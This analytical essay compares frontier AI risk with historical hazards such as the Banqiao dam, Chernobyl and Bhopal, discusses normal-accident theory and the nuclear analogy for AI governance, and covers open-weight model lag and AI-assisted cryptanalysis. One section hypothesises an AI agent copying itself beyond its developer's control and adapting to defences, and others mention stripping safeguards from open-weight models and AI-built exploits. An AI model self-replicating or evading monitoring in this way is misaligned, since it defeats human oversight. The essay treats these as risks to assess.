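Chinese engineers built the Banqiao dam in the early 1950s to Soviet specifications and designed it to survive a flood expected once in 1,000 years. Officials thought it could never collapse and called it an "iron dam". In 1958 and 1959 they built more than a hundred smaller dams in the region. The hydrologist Chen Xing objected that the government was storing water while neglecting the dykes, riverbeds and channels that carried floods away, and Party officials removed him from his job. According to Human Rights Watch, officials also allowed Banqiao to hold 32 million cubic metres more water than it was designed to hold safely.

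The Association of State Dam Safety Officials describes the storm as roughly a once-in-2,000-years event. Silt partly blocked the sluice gates, and the telephone lines failed. On the evening of 7 August, local officials met to review the threatened dams but did not discuss Banqiao. The dam gave way a few hours later and released about 600 million cubic metres of water, which crossed the plain at nearly 50 kilometres an hour. In Shahedian, just below the dam, the authorities had ordered an evacuation, and 827 of 6,000 people died. In the neighbouring Wencheng commune, where they had not, about half of 36,000 people died.

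The water had nowhere to drain, as Chen had warned, and nine days later it still trapped more than a million people. The highest estimate, from eight senior government advisers, apparently includes deaths from hunger and disease in those weeks. The official figure of 26,000 covers only deaths from the flood itself and replaced an earlier official figure of about 85,000. Even 26,000, the lowest figure, is close to the 27,000 cancer deaths that Gronlund projected worldwide over decades from Chernobyl.

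Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the danger came from storing water, which people did long before they had electricity. According to PreventionWeb, a dam failure at Marib in Yemen displaced 50,000 people in the sixth century. Narayanan and Kapoor could also say, correctly, that electric motors in factories never posed a comparable risk. But electricity is a product, and dams and reactors are two ways of making it. Households and factories can adopt electricity gradually and safely while a power company runs a few sites that could each kill thousands of people.

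### Five hazards compared

The table compares large dams with the other four hazards. The number of chemical plants comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who writes in *Accidents, Normal* that hundreds of plants with Bhopal's catastrophic potential have existed for decades.

| Hazard | Hazard sources | What carries the harm | Dependence on adoption | Possible containment | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
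| Nuclear arsenals | 9 states, with thousands of warheads | Intended use, then perhaps smoke | None at first; civilian programmes later helped some states | Almost none after launch | Minutes |
| Power reactors | About 415 | Wind and rain | More nuclear electricity usually means more reactors | Containment building | Seconds to days at the reactor, days to weeks for milk |
| Pathogen laboratories | About 3,500 at level 3, 43 to 110 at level 4 | Contagion, or wind for anthrax | Depends on how many keep a contagious pathogen | Sealed rooms, immunity, quarantine | Days to months |
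| Chemical plants | Hundreds like Bhopal | Gas | Weak; depends on the stock at each site | Smaller stocks, cooling, scrubbers | Minutes to hours |
| Large dams | More than 22,000 in China alone in 2000 | Water | Grows with demand for stored water and power | Spillways, lower reservoirs | Hours to days |

Of these hazards, only nuclear weapons are meant to cause harm, so their safeguards have to prevent a decision to fire or a mistake that leads to it. Contagious pathogens are the only hazard of the three that can multiply after leaving the site.

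Even a short time to respond can be enough. Perrow contrasts the Vaiont dam in Italy, where 3,000 people died without warning, with the Teton dam in the United States, where people had a few hours' notice and few died. At Banqiao, the rain began more than two days before the collapse, but most people downstream never got a warning.

### Three meanings of "independent of adoption"

Calling a catastrophic risk independent of adoption may mean that a catastrophe is possible even when almost nobody uses the technology. The bombs of 1945 and the accidents at Mayak and Windscale in 1957 show this for nuclear technology, because they happened when civilian nuclear power barely existed. The 1977 influenza is strong evidence that the same is true of pathogen research, since a single programme could have released it. Bhopal is weaker evidence because farmers already used pesticides widely, though the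 plant's tank would have been just as dangerous if it had been the only one in the world.

The phrase can also mean that the size of a catastrophe depends on physics or biology rather than market share. This too is largely true. Chernobyl's fallout would have travelled just as far if no other country had owned a reactor, and the spread of the 1977 influenza depended on how many people lacked immunity.

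But people choose many of the physical quantities. Managers at Bhopal filled the tank, and officials in Henan stored extra water and let people settle on land that had been left empty for floods. Adoption can also affect size indirectly. Perrow says that American power companies enlarged a small navy reactor design beyond a safe size because bigger plants were cheaper to run.

The chance of a catastrophe can rise with the number of sites. A dam built to Banqiao's standard has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of meeting a flood larger than it was designed for. If all of China's 22,000 large dams were built to that standard, about 22 a year would face such a flood on average, although many would survive it. The failures may come in clusters, because one storm can break dozens of dams, but adding dams still increases the number of failures.

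Operators can offset the increase by making each site safer. If the number of sites doubles, they must halve each site's yearly chance of an accident to keep the expected number of accidents the same. Nuclear weapons might be an exception if Waltz was right that they make governments more cautious, but caution about deliberate attacks would not prevent false alarms.

The number of hazard sources can grow independently of adoption, though. Henan, for example, gained a hundred dams in two years because of a political campaign. To judge whether slow adoption gives a government time to prepare, one would have to know how quickly hazard sources are increasing.

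### Are such accidents inevitable?

Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. His theory, which he developed after Three Mile Island, relies on two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand, whereas a failure in a linear system, such as an assembly line, has predictable effects. A system is tightly coupled if its processes run fast, in a fixed order and with little slack, so that one failure causes the next before anyone can intervene.

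When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will eventually combine and defeat the safeguards. Perrow calls this a system accident, and considers it "normal", even if rare, because it follows from the system's design. More safeguards may not help, since they add parts that can interact. He puts nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, chemical plants and genetic engineering in this group. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, because a dean can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Dams are tightly coupled but not complex. He recommends that society abandon, shrink or redesign technologies whose possible harm is extreme.

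Three Mile Island fits the theory well. Perrow counted four failures in the accident, three of which had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of them separately. The false alarm Petrov faced in 1983 also fits, because sunlight, clouds and new software combined in a way nobody had expected.

Perrow's theory best explains an accident that hurt almost nobody, but mostly doesn't explain those that killed thousands. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) says Bhopal and Chernobyl bore out his warnings "perfectly", but Perrow says neither was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. He may be too strict about Chernobyl, where the operators did not understand how parts of the reactor interacted, although its chief designer knew about the problem with the control rods. The Banqiao dam was a linear system that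 received more water than it could release.

Other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous technology with very few accidents. La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, described American air traffic control, the US Navy's aircraft carriers and a Californian power company whose grid included the Diablo Canyon reactor. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists practices such organisations share, including backup channels, constant training, learning from near misses and letting the people closest to a danger act on it. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

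Petrov's judgment also supports this view, as does the fact that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Bhopal, the SARS infections in Singapore and Taipei, and Chernobyl all involved organisations that lacked some of these practices, but this supports the view only indirectly because it does not prove that better training would have been enough. Sagan compared both theories with the near misses he found in the American nuclear forces, and Perrow reports that Sagan found the high-reliability view inadequate. But Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the same near misses could show either how lucky the armed forces were or how well their defences worked.

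Leveson and colleagues criticise both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. Perrow's chart implies that aircraft and nuclear weapons should have more accidents than mines, but they have fewer. He also admitted that he might have placed some industries on the chart partly by their accident records, which would make the theory circular. The high-reliability researchers studied stable, well-understood technologies in organisations that could put safety first. They observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain can cancel flights in bad weather, and air traffic controllers, who keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

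The sailor's authority to call off a landing works because doing so is nearly always safe. Operators at Bhopal had no safe way to stop once the tank was boiling, and at Chernobyl the emergency stop increased the power. A good safety culture is therefore most useful where engineers have also provided a safe way to stop. Leveson and colleagues think the most effective measure is usually to remove the hazard or simplify the system. This is close to Perrow's advice and to Kletz's argument for keeping smaller stocks of hazardous materials.

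### The plants that did not explode

High-reliability researchers chose organisations with good records, while people who write about disasters choose sites with terrible ones. Both choices make it hard to tell what caused the outcome. Perrow notes that investigators who find two conditions at a plant after an accident blame those conditions, but nobody investigates the plants that had both and no accident. According to Time's *Hazards Of a Toxic Wasteland*, plants in five American states stored or used methyl isocyanate in 1984, as Bhopal did. Researchers doing a careful study would have to establish how many of those plants had the same faults as Bhopal.

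One clear disaster is enough to prove that a technology can cause a catastrophe even when few sites use it. But famous disasters cannot show how often such sites fail or how bad a typical failure is. Perrow cites a US government calculation that 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years had the potential to be as catastrophic as Bhopal. None became a catastrophe, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses was different. If those releases were comparable and independent, the record is still compatible with a chance of up to 16 percent that the next one would become a catastrophe.

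A fair sample would begin with a list of sites drawn up without knowing which ones had failed. *Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry* describes something close to this, in which the rules that followed Bhopal required more than 15,000 American facilities to report five years of accidents. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 American refineries over five years and found a significant link between a refinery's available resources and its accidental releases. He suggests that budget cuts can tighten the coupling in a plant, which fits what happened at Bhopal. However, he measured spills, and ordinary spills may have different causes from catastrophes.

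The sample would also have to include near misses and sites that did not fail. The CDC says the 2008 explosion at Institute, West Virginia, could have released methyl isocyanate and killed or injured hundreds or thousands more people. At Oroville in California in 2017, the authorities evacuated more than 180,000 people and the dam survived. In Henan, officials had reduced the number of sluice gates at the Suya Lake dam from a planned twelve to five, but the dam survived the 1975 typhoon because workers had finished repairs eight days earlier.

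A study of accident risk would need to cover many countries and decades. Soon after the Bhopal disaster in India, the Los Angeles Times' *Concern for Safety* noted that no accident in the American chemical industry had killed large numbers of people in nearly four decades. Someone who had studied only American plants might have concluded that such a disaster was almost impossible, even though an American company partly owned the Bhopal plant.

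Choosing whole technologies creates the same problem. A forecaster who picks nuclear weapons and pathogen laboratories should also consider technologies that seemed comparably dangerous and caused no known catastrophe. Perrow placed genetic engineering beside nuclear plants on his chart, and no one has established that it caused a disaster on that scale. Many people also feared that computers would fail together at the start of 2000. Some failed, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. He also credited extensive repairs beforehand, so even in this case it is unclear what would have happened if nobody had worried.

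## Whether nuclear and laboratory comparisons mislead about AI

The people who build AI often compare it to nuclear technology. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has cited the IAEA as a model for an international body to govern AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for an agency on the same scale. Horowitz and Kahn describe both proposals in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They think the comparison is mistaken because AI lacks what made nuclear weapons controllable. They are mostly right about that, but some of the differences that are good reasons not to copy nuclear policy are also reasons to worry more, because they make AI harder to control.

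### Reactors for accidents, weapons for armies

In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call nuclear weapons "the wrong analogy" for AI outside military uses. They write that "the right analogy is nuclear power" for accidents with otherwise harmless AI products.

This claim is only about whether countries will neglect safety to get ahead of each other. The passage it comes from sets aside misuse, including cyberattacks on other countries, so it gives no reason to reject the weapons comparison for someone who uses AI to attack. The authors make separate arguments about attackers, including that nobody can keep AI in few hands for long.

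The reactor comparison is reasonable for accidents in one respect, because a company that sells electricity or software suffers when its product fails. It is weaker on where the harm falls. Fallout thins out with distance, but a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy, so customers in fifty countries could run into it on the same day. Later in the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn that if many applications rely on one model, attackers can exploit a single weakness in all of them, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They use this to argue against leaving powerful AI to a few companies, but it is also a reason to doubt that accidents will stay local. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled twelve generators, and that is probably a better precedent than the fallout. However, a developer can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own servers, and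 nobody could have rebuilt fifteen RBMK reactors that quickly.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) discusses the military exception and uses nuclear arms control as its main model. Its reasons include that the stakes are comparable and that AI researchers already have intuitions about nuclear deterrence. Those intuitions make the comparison easier to explain, but they don't affect its accuracy.

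### Uranium and chips

A country needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build a nuclear weapon, and governments have controlled the weapons largely by controlling these materials. In their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military force, and was enforceable only because of this physical bottleneck. They see no equivalent for AI, because the main techniques are widely known.

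AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium is the advanced chips that developers use to train models. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments treat these chips as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming each buyer, and a chip could report its approximate location and shut down if someone moved it to a forbidden country. They argue this would work because computing power largely determines what a model can do, citing a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used and scores on standard tests.

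Horowitz and Kahn reply that smugglers have already taken large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips to China, that Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. The last objection is compatible with the correlation, because bigger training runs can keep producing better models while the number of chips needed for any particular result falls every year.

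The comparison with uranium also fails after training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens training a model to enriching uranium because both start from an input that is hard to produce. But an enrichment plant has to keep running to supply more bombs, while a single training run produces a file that people can copy without limit. Chip controls can therefore limit who trains a model much better than who uses copies of it.

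Running a copy of a model still takes chips, but far fewer than training it. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had several models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through, so these prices don't show what a successful attack would cost. Even so, an attacker on a small budget could afford hundreds of attempts.

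### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

The argument about materials depends on how long a capability stays with the companies that developed it. Researchers estimate this by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service.

The newest estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is based on the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

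Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used its own index and found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January 2026. Its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about three months for October 2025. The lag is longer for hacking. AISI put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar figure in October with a newer model. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a much longer lag on tests with private questions.

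| Source | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months (6 for the best American model) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
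| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The private tests are probably the better evidence, because a developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so all the estimates may be too low.

Models can also differ greatly in ability when the lag between them is short. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind at its release by Raschka's measure. But in a British and American study of hacking ability that July, it scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed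 American models, though probably the best open-weight model when it came out. In April, two closed models had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured, so a model only a few months behind could miss most of the recent progress.

Still, the critics are right about the bottleneck. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima, even with spies inside the American programme, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. For AI, every estimate in the table puts the wait before anyone can download a comparable model at under a year. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that if nonproliferation can delay the spread of AI by only a few months, governments should put their effort into resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

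One possible reply is that the lag reflects the choices of a handful of well-funded companies, which publish their weights and could stop. A terrorist group could not have trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, so in that sense a bottleneck exists. But a single release by any capable company in any country removes it. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, which is more realistic than relying on it to keep others out permanently. If uranium was what kept the bomb in few hands, a dangerous technology without an equivalent will reach more people.

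### Warheads cannot be copied

Nuclear knowledge did spread by copying. A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Soviet spies took bomb research from the United States. But Pakistan and the Soviet Union still had to build the plants and make the fissile material, whereas someone who steals or downloads a model's weights has the finished product.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it also cannot ban a user, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. AISI notes that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them. The world's nuclear arsenal shrank by more than four fifths after 1986, but nobody can count or delete every copy of a published file.

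The American government once classified encryption software as a weapon under its export rules and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the code of one encryption method on T-shirts. Courts and later administrations rolled back most of the controls, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan cite this history as a warning against restricting software, and it is a fair warning that restrictions can fail and do harm. But encryption mostly hides messages, and no copy of it could attack a hospital's computers by itself, so officials who were wrong about encryption would not necessarily be wrong about AI.

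### Mostly peaceful uses

AI is useful in almost every industry, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Horowitz and Kahn add that having more physicists also makes it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, yet no government regulates physics degrees as it regulates weapons.

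AI's many harmless uses are a strong reason to expect controls on it to be more disruptive than controls on nuclear technology. A ban on private uranium enrichment inconveniences hardly anyone, while a ban on capable AI models would deprive millions of people of something useful. But these uses are weak evidence that AI is less dangerous, because a technology with countless harmless uses can still contain a concentrated hazard, as the chemical industry did at Bhopal. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its consequences rather than its physics, and with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and the two comparisons are compatible.

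Generality also makes it harder to say which uses to forbid. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched for a reactor or for a bomb, but a model that finds software flaws does the same work whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an attacker who asks a model for a persuasive email. The model lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the request doesn't include the rest of the plan. They conclude that defences belong mostly outside the model, in email filters and secure browsers. Such defences work better against fraud than against an attack that has to succeed only once.

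Horowitz and Kahn also distinguish technologies by how much an old version is worth. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This fits most commercial and military uses. A hacker or a terrorist, though, may only need a model that is good enough for one particular task, and someone else's better model would protect against an attack only if it were used for defence.

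### What can outsiders see?

A nuclear test shakes the ground and enrichment plants are hard to hide, but progress in software leaves no such trace. The usual reply is that the largest AI projects need enormous buildings. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites Amazon's 960-megawatt data-centre campus beside an American nuclear power station, and notes that outsiders can detect and monitor both. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites would easily find an undeclared data centre.

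It is easier to find a data centre than to tell what it is doing, because from the air one that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI programs could inspect the code on site and report only whether the centre was following the rules, so neither side exposed its secrets, but they call the idea speculative. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) adds two limits that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a leading case for controlling chips. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and the release of trained weights could undermine any hardware control. Hatz also reports a more hopeful study by Baker, who thinks the task could become no harder than what inspectors have handled with nuclear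 weapons if they concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

Nuclear inspection was never very reliable, as Iraq's secret programme showed, so the contrast with AI is smaller than it first appears. Outsiders can also study a released AI model more freely than any warhead, by using it. They know least about the models that companies are still developing, and watching buildings would reveal little about what those models can do.

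### Hiroshima and the failure to agree

Nobody could doubt after August 1945 that an atomic bomb would destroy a city, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all. Several of the studies Hatz reviews give this disagreement as a reason to expect less cooperation. But Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that it is too simple to say the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki persuaded leaders to stop the spread of the bomb.

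The dates support this reply. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled raw materials and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was not signed until 1968. Although everyone agreed that the bomb was dangerous, the superpowers built tens of thousands more, and the number of warheads kept rising until 1986.

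Hiroshima changed what a sceptic could reasonably say about nuclear weapons, and AI has had no such event. A better comparison for AI today may be the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first nuclear test. During that time the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep their results secret, with limited or ambiguous success, according to a study by Grace that Hatz summarises. This comparison is also imperfect, because physicists could calculate that a chain reaction was possible before anyone had built a bomb, while nobody can do a similar calculation for an AI catastrophe.

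### Where laboratories fit better

Someone who steals one sample of a pathogen can grow more without any rare material, just as someone who steals a model can copy it. Hendrycks and colleagues already compare the control of model weights with the secrecy around methods for making bioweapons, which anyone could use indefinitely once they were published. They also want AI companies to detect malicious requests, much as DNA-synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens.

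AI would most closely resemble an escaped pathogen if an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, began copying itself to machines outside its developer's control. The number of copies, like the number of influenza cases, could keep growing if each copy led on average to more than one new copy before someone shut it down.

Internet worms have already spread like this and caused billions of dollars of damage. They were small programs that ran on ordinary computers, whereas Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters and would fill roughly a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. Few machines could run a copy, which probably limits how far such an agent could spread. But that limit is weakening. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from at most a year earlier.

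Laboratory research can also create the hazard it studies. Fouchier's team had to make a bird flu strain that spread between ferrets to learn that one was possible, and an AI developer has to train a more capable model before anyone can test what it does. In both cases, an accident or theft can happen before any product exists, and slow diffusion offers the least protection at that stage. Laboratories illustrate this risk better than reactors, whose accidents happen mostly while they are supplying electricity.

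High-containment laboratories try to keep their samples inside, while AI companies want as many customers as possible to use their models. The comparison with containment is therefore useful mainly for the months before a model's release, or for models that a company decides never to release.

Another difference is that dangerous pathogens also occur in nature. Influenza would still cause pandemics if every laboratory closed, so there is good reason to study it, and past outbreaks have given governments vaccines, surveillance and some practice. Frontier models exist only if someone trains them, so the hazard they pose is more avoidable than pandemics are, but defenders have less experience of it, apart from what they have learned from human hackers and ordinary computer worms.

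Biologists can also measure much of what they need to know. For example, doctors could establish when SARS patients became infectious by observing them. Nobody has equivalent figures for how quickly an escaped AI agent would copy itself or how soon anyone would notice. Unlike a virus, an agent might also change its plans when it meets a particular defence.

Software defenders have one advantage over doctors, because they can send a fix to millions of computers within days. But the fix can show attackers where the weakness was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the AI model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

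### Ideas from an imperfect match

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepts most of the differences described above but thinks critics overstate their importance, because many of the works draw lessons that don't depend on the two technologies being closely alike.

Some works borrow concepts from the nuclear age. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter each other from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage the project. Stafford and colleagues combine a model of arms races with one of competition for patents, and find that spending on safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Others draw warnings from nuclear history. Ord cites Soviet espionage to argue that a leading AI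 project could not count on secrecy to give it time for safety research at the end. Still others argue that because serious statesmen once considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, a similar proposal for AI is at least worth discussing.

Hatz is right that a concept can be useful even if the technologies differ. But her review cannot show that the comparison is accurate, because she included only works that used a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI. Writers who rejected the comparison altogether had little chance of being counted, so it is unsurprising that these 43 works got something useful from nuclear history.

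The warnings also depend on more similarity between the nuclear and AI cases than Hatz allows. One study in her review, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. This prediction assumes that China would regard an American plan for AI much as the Soviet Union regarded the American plan of 1946. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty preserved the advantage of five nuclear powers, and nearly every other country joined. Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the superpowers' shared interest in stopping others from getting the bomb. They may be right, but nobody can test this explanation with only one nuclear age to study.

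Hatz's argument therefore supports using the nuclear comparison as a source of ideas but not as a prediction, and the same is true of the laboratory comparison. Both can suggest what to look for, such as a scarce input or a hazard that multiplies after it escapes, but a forecaster then needs evidence from AI itself. For example, nuclear history suggested asking whether a scarce material would keep AI in few hands. The lag between the release of closed models and comparable open-weight ones shows that it would do so for months rather than decades.

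## Which class frontier AI belongs to

AI, like the chemical industry, can do several kinds of harm, and each needs its own classification. Employers may use AI in ways that put people out of work. A single person or group may use a capable model to attack others. A model may also do damage by itself while its developer or an outside tester is still testing what it can do.

### Work and productivity

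More than a billion people use AI, and programmers adopted it earlier than most. If AI could transform an industry before people reorganised their work, the change would probably appear first in software.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when undetected AI use was less common. The table gives the effect of using all three generations of tools: code completion, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

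| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180 percent and releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the people who still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and at any value below 1 a shortage of either one limits the total. A simplified version with a single stage and invented equal weights is

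output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is AI's contribution, H is human effort, both start at 1, and the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Doubling A raises output by 21 percent. Increasing A without limit raises it by only 26 percent, because the human reviewers cannot keep up.

Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase. Factory owners who attached an electric motor to their old overhead shafts had a similar experience.

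Some of the evidence suggests a faster pace than electricity's. Automatic completion alone raised releases by 10 percent, so the effect has roughly tripled within a few years. Agents that reviewed code reliably would remove part of the remaining bottleneck. But the developers chose to adopt the tools, and matching cannot fully correct for that. Software is also AI's most advanced application, so most industries are probably further behind.

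Studies differ on whether AI has hurt young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure. If AI is responsible for the American gap, it hurt one group of workers within about four years, but employment has not collapsed in any of the countries studied.

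AI's effects on work therefore belong in the same class as electricity, because the harms and benefits grow with adoption. We can be confident of this, but much less confident about whether the process will take ten years or forty. The classification would change if software releases and use began rising almost as fast as the amount of code, or if employment in jobs exposed to AI fell sharply for workers of all ages in several countries within a year or two. Narayanan argues that even with recursive self-improvement, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The bottlenecks in software support his argument as long as people still do the reviewing.

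### One researcher, one model and sixty hours

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency. In July 2026, after HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, Anthropic published an attack that effectively halved its key strength. One researcher worked on the attack with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using its models.

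The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points on which HAWK relies. Most of the human help was project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas. HAWK is secure only if it is hard to work out how one lattice maps onto another. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but they had not established whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One considered the symmetry and dismissed it as infeasible. A second worked out how to exploit it, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that they had an attack.

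For a small version called HAWK-256, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸:

2⁶⁴ / 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ = about 67 million times less work.

Larger versions remain impractical to attack. HAWK's designers would have had to double the size of its keys to regain the security they had promised, and the larger keys would have removed much of its appeal.

This research harmed nobody. HAWK was only a candidate, so no product had to change, and Anthropic had told the designers in June. The result matters here because so few people were involved. While AI tools raised software releases by 30 percent among developers who adopted them, one person with one model found a weakness that specialists had missed for two years, and no company had to reorganise first. The cryptography blog post *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) noted the next day that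 the model was not on general sale.

Human checking did slow a second result. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, in a weakened form with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the usual 10. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers needed almost a month to become confident that it was correct. They could not test it by running it, because it needs an impossible number of encrypted messages. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because it runs from beginning to end on a computer. A criminal would want an attack that can be run, like the one on HAWK, and would not need to write a paper or persuade a reviewer.

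Other models have some of the same ability. That month, university researchers and Anthropic released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks (The Hacker News, 2026). Each of five models broke between 65 and 86 percent of the easier schemes and between six and twelve full-strength ones. The results do not show that these models can break the schemes banks use, but they make it unlikely that Mythos Preview's success was a fluke.

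In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too capable at hacking for general release and restricted it to a group of industry partners so that they could prepare. A company has commercial reasons to advertise how powerful its product is, but British government testers partly confirmed the concern. They found the model little better than its recent rivals at individual hacking tasks, but potentially much better at linking them into a long attack. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), Anthropic later offered the successor, Mythos 5, only by invitation, through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. The generally available version, Fable 5, has extra safeguards.

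Restricting a model's release limits how many people could misuse it, which makes the hazard more concentrated. Open-weight models are only months behind, so the restriction mostly delays wider access to similar capabilities.

### Defenders have the same tools

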